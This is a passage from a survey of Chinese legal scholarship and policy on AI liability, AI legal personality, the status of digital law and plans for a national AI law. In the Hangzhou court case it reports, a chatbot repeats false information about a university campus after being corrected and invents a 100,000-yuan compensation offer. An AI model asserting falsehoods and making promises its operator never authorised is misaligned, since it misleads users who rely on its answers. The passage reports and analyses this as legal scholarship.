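Zhu Xiaofeng's *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), also in *The Jurist*, divides the cases differently. It proposes presuming fault when the provider acted as a processor of personal information and requiring ordinary proof of fault otherwise. If it was unclear whether the provider or the user caused the false information, both could have to compensate the victim. Zhu bases this on the Civil Code's rule on objects that fall from buildings, under which the residents who might have dropped the object share the compensation. The doctor would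 be more likely to receive compensation, but a patient who had done nothing wrong might have to pay it.

### How much the provider would pay

Xu Wei's *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), in *Law and Economy*, argues that damages against generative AI providers should usually be low because each answer normally reaches one user, providers are at worst negligent when the model generates it, and warnings make the user less likely to believe it. He would not usually award damages for emotional harm. If the user spread the statement online, he would make the user pay for the additional harm.

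He suggests that a more useful remedy for reputational harm would be for the provider to send a correction to the users who received the false statement. If it could not identify them at reasonable cost, or privacy law barred it from searching their conversations, it could publish the correction on its website. He would also have victims compensated in advance if the model was likely to repeat the statement and the provider could not prevent it.

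Xu Wei admits that low awards give providers little reason to improve. The infringements are numerous but very small, he writes, so each victim can prove little and few go to court. He concludes that regulators must impose penalties as well. In *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* (2025), published in *The Jurist*, Ding Xiaodong, who based the right to explanation on trust, gives private lawsuits a larger role. He wants tort law to focus less on individual fault and more on allocating responsibility and deterring harm.

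One copyright case gives a rough idea of the sums involved. The Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan, including the owner's reasonable costs, in a case about pictures of the television hero Ultraman. Xu Wei thinks even this amount may have been partly punitive if the service generated only a few of the pictures.

### AI as a civil subject

All these proposals would make a person or company pay. Some scholars would give AI its own legal status, which would let it hold rights or owe duties.

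Sun Na's *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024), in *Legal Forum* (法学论坛), would treat AI as a person with limited capacity, much as civil law treats an older child, and apply guardianship rules to its relations with other people. Guardians normally pay for the harm a child causes, so victims would have someone to sue. Making the provider directly liable would achieve the same result without the comparison. Guardianship also exists to protect the child, and it is unclear which interests of a chatbot a guardian would protect.

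By contrast, Yin Qiushi's *民事法律关系理论视角下的人工智能* (2024), in *Research on Rule of Law* (法治研究), treats AI only as an object. Yin accepts that the law could give AI rights but thinks this would bring small benefits and serious drawbacks, since existing rules can already assign responsibility. He also rejects the comparison between AI and companies.

Cheng gives two reasons for refusing AI legal personality at present. The first, for which he cites Feng Jue's 2018 article in *China Legal Science*, is that AI lacks anything like the general understanding of a human mind. The second is that AI has no property with which to pay and cannot form and declare an intention as a person does. The first reason becomes weaker as models improve, but greater capability does not give a model property.

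Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, told a seminar in Beijing in autumn 2026 that a legal subject need not be human, according to Beijing News's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). He said the main function of legal subjecthood is to assign responsibility, which has no necessary connection with intelligence. A company, for example, can be a legal subject without having a mind. On this view, even a very intelligent AI would qualify only if making it a legal subject helped the law decide who was responsible.

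Pan considers the question premature. For now, he would treat AI as an object and base legislation on product liability and levels of risk. He agrees with Yin about AI's present status, but his reasoning allows the answer to change. Xu Xiaoben's "formal subject" is much narrower than Sun Na's proposal, because it would help a court reason about copyright without allowing AI to own anything or make a contract.

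### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court has ruled on both legal status and liability in a case over harm from an AI "hallucination", meaning false output that looks plausible. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 describes it as the first such case in China (*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, 2026).

In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The answer contained false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. After Liang entered details from the university's website, the chatbot's next answer acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

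The court first considered whether the offer was binding. It held that AI is not a civil subject, so the chatbot could not make a legally binding declaration of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate such an offer or shown that it was willing to be bound by the output. Ordinary expectations and business customs also gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated offer.

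These reasons do not apply to every company with a chatbot. A shop that uses one to quote prices or approve refunds is telling customers what it will do, and they have better reason to rely on the answer.

On liability, the court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, and applied ordinary fault liability. It said that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, and that its text is not usually highly dangerous. It added that providers cannot sufficiently foresee and control the output, and that liability without fault could hold back the industry. Cheng also arrives at a fault standard, but he takes almost the opposite view of control, stressing the provider's technical power over accuracy. He nevertheless praised the judgment in a comment published with the newspaper report.

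The court then set out three duties for a careful provider. The provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must clearly warn users that answers can be wrong, and do so immediately in specific situations where important interests are at stake. It must also take standard industry measures to improve accuracy, such as retrieving relevant documents before the model answers. Cheng explains in the comment that the first duty concerns the result, so a provider is at fault as soon as prohibited content appears. For accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort.

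The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval. The court found that the company was not at fault. Liang also produced no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected Liang's decision about where to apply. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

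The finding on warnings is open to question. Choosing a university is arguably an important interest, but the court relied on general warnings. The chatbot had also repeated the false information after Liang corrected it. Under Xu Wei's approach, a court might have had to decide whether a correction typed into the chat counted as notice to the company.

In its reported reasoning, the Hangzhou court relied on statutes and the Interim Measures and mentioned none of the articles. Its approach partly resembles Zhang's defence, in that both let a provider escape liability by showing that it took the expected precautions. But the court also considered industry practice, whereas Zhang would accept compliance with regulators' requirements, and his proposal concerned personal data in training.

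Without proof of loss or causation, Liang would probably have lost under product liability too, so the case is a poor test of the competing rules. If Liang had relied on the answer, missed a deadline and spent 3,000 yuan on another application, the company would still have won under the Hangzhou court's approach, provided its precautions were adequate. Product liability would have made those precautions irrelevant, but Liang would have had to show that the false answer was a defect and that the law covered purely financial loss. Lin's disclosure rule could have helped Liang challenge the precautions, for example by using the logs to show that the system had retrieved the university's correct page and the model had contradicted it.

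## Digital law as a field and the proposals for a national AI law, 2023 to 2026

The Hangzhou court applied the ordinary rules of the Civil Code to a chatbot. Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the traditional branches of law can handle digital technology in general. Some regard digital law as a field of its own, while others think digital technology only gives civil, criminal and administrative lawyers new cases to work on. The disagreement also affects the planned national AI law, because a single statute is easier to justify if AI raises problems that span the existing branches.

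### Peng Chengxin and the status of digital law

Peng Chengxin (彭诚信), a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published 数字法学的前提性命题与核心范式 ("The premises and core paradigm of digital law") in the first issue of *China Legal Science* for 2023. In their 2024 review of the field, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang cite Peng, Ma Changshan and Zeng Yun for the view that digital law is modern law itself, upgraded for the digital age, rather than an addition to modern law or a new branch of it. When they repeat this view later, they cite Ma but not Peng, so the wording may be Ma's. Ma had published an article on the theory of digital law in *China Legal Science* in 2022.

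If digital law is an upgrade of the whole legal system rather than a new branch, specialists in contract or tort can't leave it to others. They have to revise their own subjects, and someone has to show which of their concepts no longer work.

Sun Jianwei, the journal editor whose account of Chinese law journals appeared in 2026, cites Peng's article for the more practical point that digital law combines remedies from several branches of law. If a clinic sells its patient list, for example, the patients can sue, the regulator can impose a fine, and prosecutors may be able to bring charges. A civil lawyer who studies only the patients' lawsuit will misjudge how well the law protects them.

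Peng's later work in other journals leans towards this practical version. *领域法学视野下的数字法问题* (2024), in 政法论丛, treats digital law as "field law", meaning research organised around an area of social life, such as farming or the environment, which is meant to complement the traditional branches of law. In *论数字伦理的法律之治* (2026), in a Shanghai University journal, Peng argues that the basic values of digital society are the same as those offline, starting with equal respect for persons. If the values are the same, an upgrade has less to change, although old values can need new rules.

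A 2023 document from the central Party and government offices endorsed digital law but, as Song Baozhen and Zhao point out, did not explain how the new discipline relates to law as a whole. Most scholars they reviewed still consider digital law part of the discipline of law.

Song Weizhi asks whether digital law has really arrived and concludes that it has not. First, he argues, it has no problems of its own, because its questions are really about technology and lawyers can answer them by improving existing theory. Second, it has no theory of its own, so the name is only a loose label for places where people use technology.

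Sun Jianwei replies that this standard would rule out any young discipline, since a field can't be mature before it exists, and that several accepted legal subjects also have no code of their own. He also points to existing master's and doctoral programmes, research teams and scholarly associations. These are good evidence that digital law is a discipline in the administrative sense, but they don't answer Song Weizhi's second reason, since a university can open a doctoral programme without having a theory.

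He Songwei (2025), in *领域法学的理论反思与证成*, takes a position between them, supporting research across the branches but objecting to declaring a new independent discipline before it has a research paradigm, which he thinks produces a false prosperity. *论数字法学研究范式的转向* (2024) defends the field on more modest grounds, arguing that its research has always centred on legal relationships and that the technical material only supplies evidence. This defence is persuasive for most of the articles on liability, which are about who owes what to whom. But accepting it also means accepting much of Song Weizhi's case, because the older branches study legal relationships too.

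### Counting the articles

Whatever its status, the field has grown quickly. Sun Jianwei searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, in March 2025 and compared digital law papers with all law papers in CSSCI journals:

| Year | Digital law papers | All law papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 787 | 8,875 | 8.9% |
| 2018 | 1,063 | 7,920 | 13.4% |
| 2020 | 1,429 | 8,453 | 16.9% |
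| 2022 | 1,924 | 8,526 | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 1,975 | 8,511 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | 1,935 | 8,285 | 23.4% |

Almost all the growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Digital law's share had already reached 22.6% that year. In 2024 the number of digital law papers fell slightly, and their share rose only because the total number of law papers fell faster. Over the whole period, the number of law papers outside the category fell from 8,088 to 6,350. Some of that drop may reflect a change of vocabulary, if authors who would once have written about fraud now write about online fraud.

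Sun Jianwei counted papers in the database's law categories that matched any of 13 search terms: digital law, artificial intelligence, algorithms, large models, deepfakes, self-driving, robots, networks, big data, platform liability, blockchain, the metaverse and personal information. A paper on defamation in an online forum could match "networks" without mentioning AI, so the 23.4% covers digital subjects in general, and the share for AI alone must be lower.

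The figures also combine all the CSSCI journals, so they don't show whether *China Legal Science* led the trend or followed it. Sun Jianwei credits law journals with leading it by commissioning articles and organizing special themes. His own journal, *Oriental Law*, has done a good deal of this, so he has some stake in that explanation.

His only count for a single journal is for the English edition, where 11 of the 30 articles in the first five issues of 2024, or about 37%, dealt directly with digital law. This is well above the CSSCI share, but the sample is small and he appears to have classified the articles by subject instead of using the search terms. He offers the figure as an example of how China presents its digital law to foreign readers, and the editors of an English edition may well choose such subjects for that reason. The figure can't be used to estimate the proportion in the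 Chinese journal.

The Chinese journal published at least five articles on digital law in 2024. Three of them, by Xu Xiaoben, Lin Huanmin and Zhang Xinbao, concern AI. Sun Jianwei's is about digital property. The fifth, Peng Yue's *数字丝绸之路跨国法律秩序的建构与完善* (2024), concerns China's digital infrastructure projects abroad, and its abstract doesn't mention AI. Peng Yue argues that the Chinese government can spread its rules without a treaty because Chinese companies dominate the building and running of these projects, but that host countries' control over their own data limits this "Beijing effect".

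### What other scholars cite

Citations measure influence better than the number of articles does. The notes to Song Baozhen and Zhao's review cite nine articles from *China Legal Science*, more than from any other journal, followed by seven from *Oriental Law*. The nine include Peng's article and two by Ma. The others cover subjects such as competition law, court data and the state's duty to protect personal information.

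But the review does not cite the journal's main articles on liability and algorithms. On harm caused by self-driving cars, Song Baozhen and Zhao cite a 2017 article in *Science of Law*, not Feng Jue. On the right to explanation, they cite Zhang Linghan (*Science of Law*, 2018) and Zhang Endian (*Legal Forum*, 2019), who both wrote before Ding Xiaodong. This is only one selective review, and other scholars have relied on Feng, Su Yu and Ding. Even so, the journal seems to have had more influence on the general theory of digital law than on any particular rule about AI.

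### Too many risks, too few answers

Sun Jianwei thinks that much of the field's growth has added little knowledge. He writes that the worst of the articles that list risks and remedies repeat assorted risks that earlier authors had already found in the underlying technology, and offer declarations that nobody could apply as remedies. He says some authors even propose regulating dangers they have only imagined. He also complains that the field's best-known ideas, such as "code is law", come from abroad, although China has often legislated early.

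Digital law research has limited practical use for several reasons. Few legal scholars have technical training, and Sun Jianwei suspects that science fiction has shaped how some of them understand the technology. Other problems cross borders and require cooperation between governments, which scholarship cannot provide. Sun summarizes the result as basic research that lacks a firm foundation and applied research that cannot be put into practice.

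Liu Yanhong had made a harsher criticism in *Oriental Law* in 2019. According to Song Baozhen and Zhao, she argued that AI had not challenged the basic doctrines of law at all, and that the only difficulty was applying familiar knowledge in new settings. She thought researchers who abandoned doctrinal method were drifting towards claims that nobody could test.

Sun Jianwei accepts the warning but defends exploratory work. He argues that technologies can quickly go from speculation to fact, and that it is acceptable for early scholarship to be wrong, since a mistaken article does less harm than having no ideas when the problem arrives. He expects debate to separate the real problems from the false ones. Feng's article on self-driving cars supports his argument, since it came out four years before Shenzhen had to decide who pays for a crash. His defence is weaker for a patchwork article, which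 explores nothing. He wants journals to prefer narrow questions and let general theory develop from the answers.

### Where the national law stands

On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published their legislative plans for the year, both quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. It also planned separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, but did not set a date for considering a bill.

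The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, repeated the commitment on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its high-technology department, said the government would speed up "foundational" and comprehensive legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

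Cities and provinces have moved faster. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted the first local regulations on the AI industry in 2022. Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes a second wave of local legislation. By October 2026, drafts from Jiangsu province and from Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, Guangzhou's was approaching its third, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had consulted the public on theirs. The new drafts still refer to promoting the industry in their titles, but they contain more duties than the 2022 regulations.

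Jiangsu's draft is the most interesting for the debate on algorithms. In fields such as health care, finance and the courts, if an algorithmic decision may affect someone's rights or the public interest, the AI provider would have to explain it in terms the person can understand, if they ask. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives a right to an explanation only when the decision has a "major effect", so someone refused a 200-yuan credit limit might get an explanation under the Jiangsu draft but not under national law. Hangzhou's draft would require providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable, and to tell users about their basic principles and limits.

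Local legislatures cannot settle the larger questions of civil law. Outlook Weekly's interviewees wanted national law to state that AI has no legal personality and that humans bear responsibility, and to divide liability among the provider, the deployer and the user. Such a statement would confirm what the Hangzhou court has already held. Dividing liability is much harder, as the disagreement between Cheng Xiao, Zheng Zhifeng and Lin Huanmin over fault and product liability shows.

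### One law now, or later

Li Shuguang, dean of the law school at Tianjin University, wants a Basic Law on AI soon. He argued at a public discussion in September 2026, reported in China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), that AI now acts in the world and no longer just processes information. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, therefore need rules on identity, authorisation, records and control. If an agent orders the wrong goods, for instance, a court has to know whose agent it was and what it had permission to buy. Existing contract law can settle part of this, but it cannot make companies keep the records.

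*从部门立法到领域立法* (2024) gives another reason for a single law, which is that legislating one branch of law at a time produces fragmented rules, while digital risks occur in combination. This applies the earlier argument for field law to statutes.

Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favors making separate rules first and unifying them later. He told Legal Daily that China's small, quick measures have worked on particular problems and that uses of AI differ too much for one detailed statute. He thinks a statute that tried to cover everything now could end up as empty principles. He would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules work, and he expects court cases and local experiments to supply material for a later statute.

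Zhi also wants to move the rules on algorithm registration and safety assessment from ministerial measures to a higher level of law. This partly addresses the concern that separate rules must be weak, because a separate rule can also be a statute. But he sets no clear point at which to stop waiting, and since AI keeps changing, all three of his conditions could remain unmet for years.

In the same report Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, proposes a framework statute that would name the values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, and specify which body decides each question and by what procedure. Detailed rules could then change without a new statute. Of the proposals for early legislation, this one depends least on predicting how the technology will develop. However, unless legislators added a section on compensation, courts would still apply the ordinary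 rules on liability, and the user in Hangzhou would have been no better off.

Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, published in *The Jurist*, thinks the time for a unified law has not fully come. Mei's reasons are that law adapts to technology slowly and only in part, legislators have not yet changed their way of thinking, and a unified statute for a new field ought to contain something new and systematic. Mei would base the statute on regulating deep-learning algorithms and on the relationship between humans and machines. Regulating the algorithms depends on the demanding task of opening the "black box", the inside of a model that nobody can fully explain. The Hangzhou court decided a chatbot case without doing this, although it left the question of accuracy largely to industry practice.

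These positions are closer than their labels make them seem. The State Council plans a comprehensive law and separate rules at the same time, and Zhi wants a unified law eventually. The sharper disagreement is about what the law should contain.

Lin Huanmin's article in *China Legal Science* objected to building the law on levels of risk. Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University makes a related objection in *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. He distinguishes what a system can do from how well it understands and judges, and argues that danger arises when either is wrong for the task. For example, a powerful model that cannot explain its outputs may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital, while a weaker system with clear limits may be acceptable in both. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by their field of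 use and its effect on fundamental rights, and for paying too little attention to their abilities.

The idea explains why a good answer from a chatbot is poor evidence that it can replace a doctor. As a basis for legislation, it has the same problem as a list of risks, because a general chatbot has no single task. Sun Xiaoxia's four groups are also largely defined by field: courts and education, medicine and driving, finance and public administration, and media and industry. A regulator would need a separate rule for systems used in all these fields.

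### Drafts by scholars

Some scholars have written full drafts of an AI law, known as expert drafts. A project group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023 and has revised it since. It would require permits for products and services on a "negative list" and only registration for others. A second group, which included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published a scholars' proposal in March 2024 that puts special duties on "critical" AI. Both drafts sort AI by importance or danger, so Lin's objection applies to them. Zhejiang University has also produced a proposal, which Caixin listed among its reports in October 2026.

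The first two groups released their drafts as independent documents, not as articles in *China Legal Science*. Of the proposals on the design of a national law, only Lin's clearly appeared in this journal. Mei wrote in *The Jurist*, Wang Yi's proposal to base AI legislation on trust appeared in *Academic Monthly*, and Zhi and Dai spoke to a newspaper. Zhang Xinbao's and Xu Xiaoben's articles in *China Legal Science* dealt with training data and copyright, which are narrower questions that a national law might include.

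### From an article to a statute

One way an article can reach legislators is through an author who also advises them, as Shi Jianzhong does. He is a senior government adviser and a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, and he urged progress on AI legislation in Legal Daily in December 2025, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). Because he made this argument in a newspaper, his case is not evidence of the effect of a journal article.

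Proposals can also reach legislators through research funded by the China Law Society and through its bulletins for law-makers. A scholar could put the same proposal in a funded report, a bulletin and an article. If legislators read only the bulletin, a later reader who compared the article with the statute would wrongly credit the journal.

Publication dates can mislead in the same way. Wang Xixin's article on the state's duty to protect personal information appeared in the first 2021 issue of *China Legal Science*, a few months before the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law. But the legislature had published its first draft in October 2020, so the article could have affected later changes to the text but not the decision to legislate. Ding's article on the right to explanation came out after the law passed, so it could influence only how courts and scholars read Article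 24.

Legal Daily did not name any journal article as an influence on the May 2026 plans in its account of them. A historian would need more direct evidence than a resemblance to show that an article influenced a provision, such as a drafter's memoir, an official explanation that cites the article, or drafts that changed after the author testified. The documented influence of the articles on AI in *China Legal Science* has so far been on other scholars.
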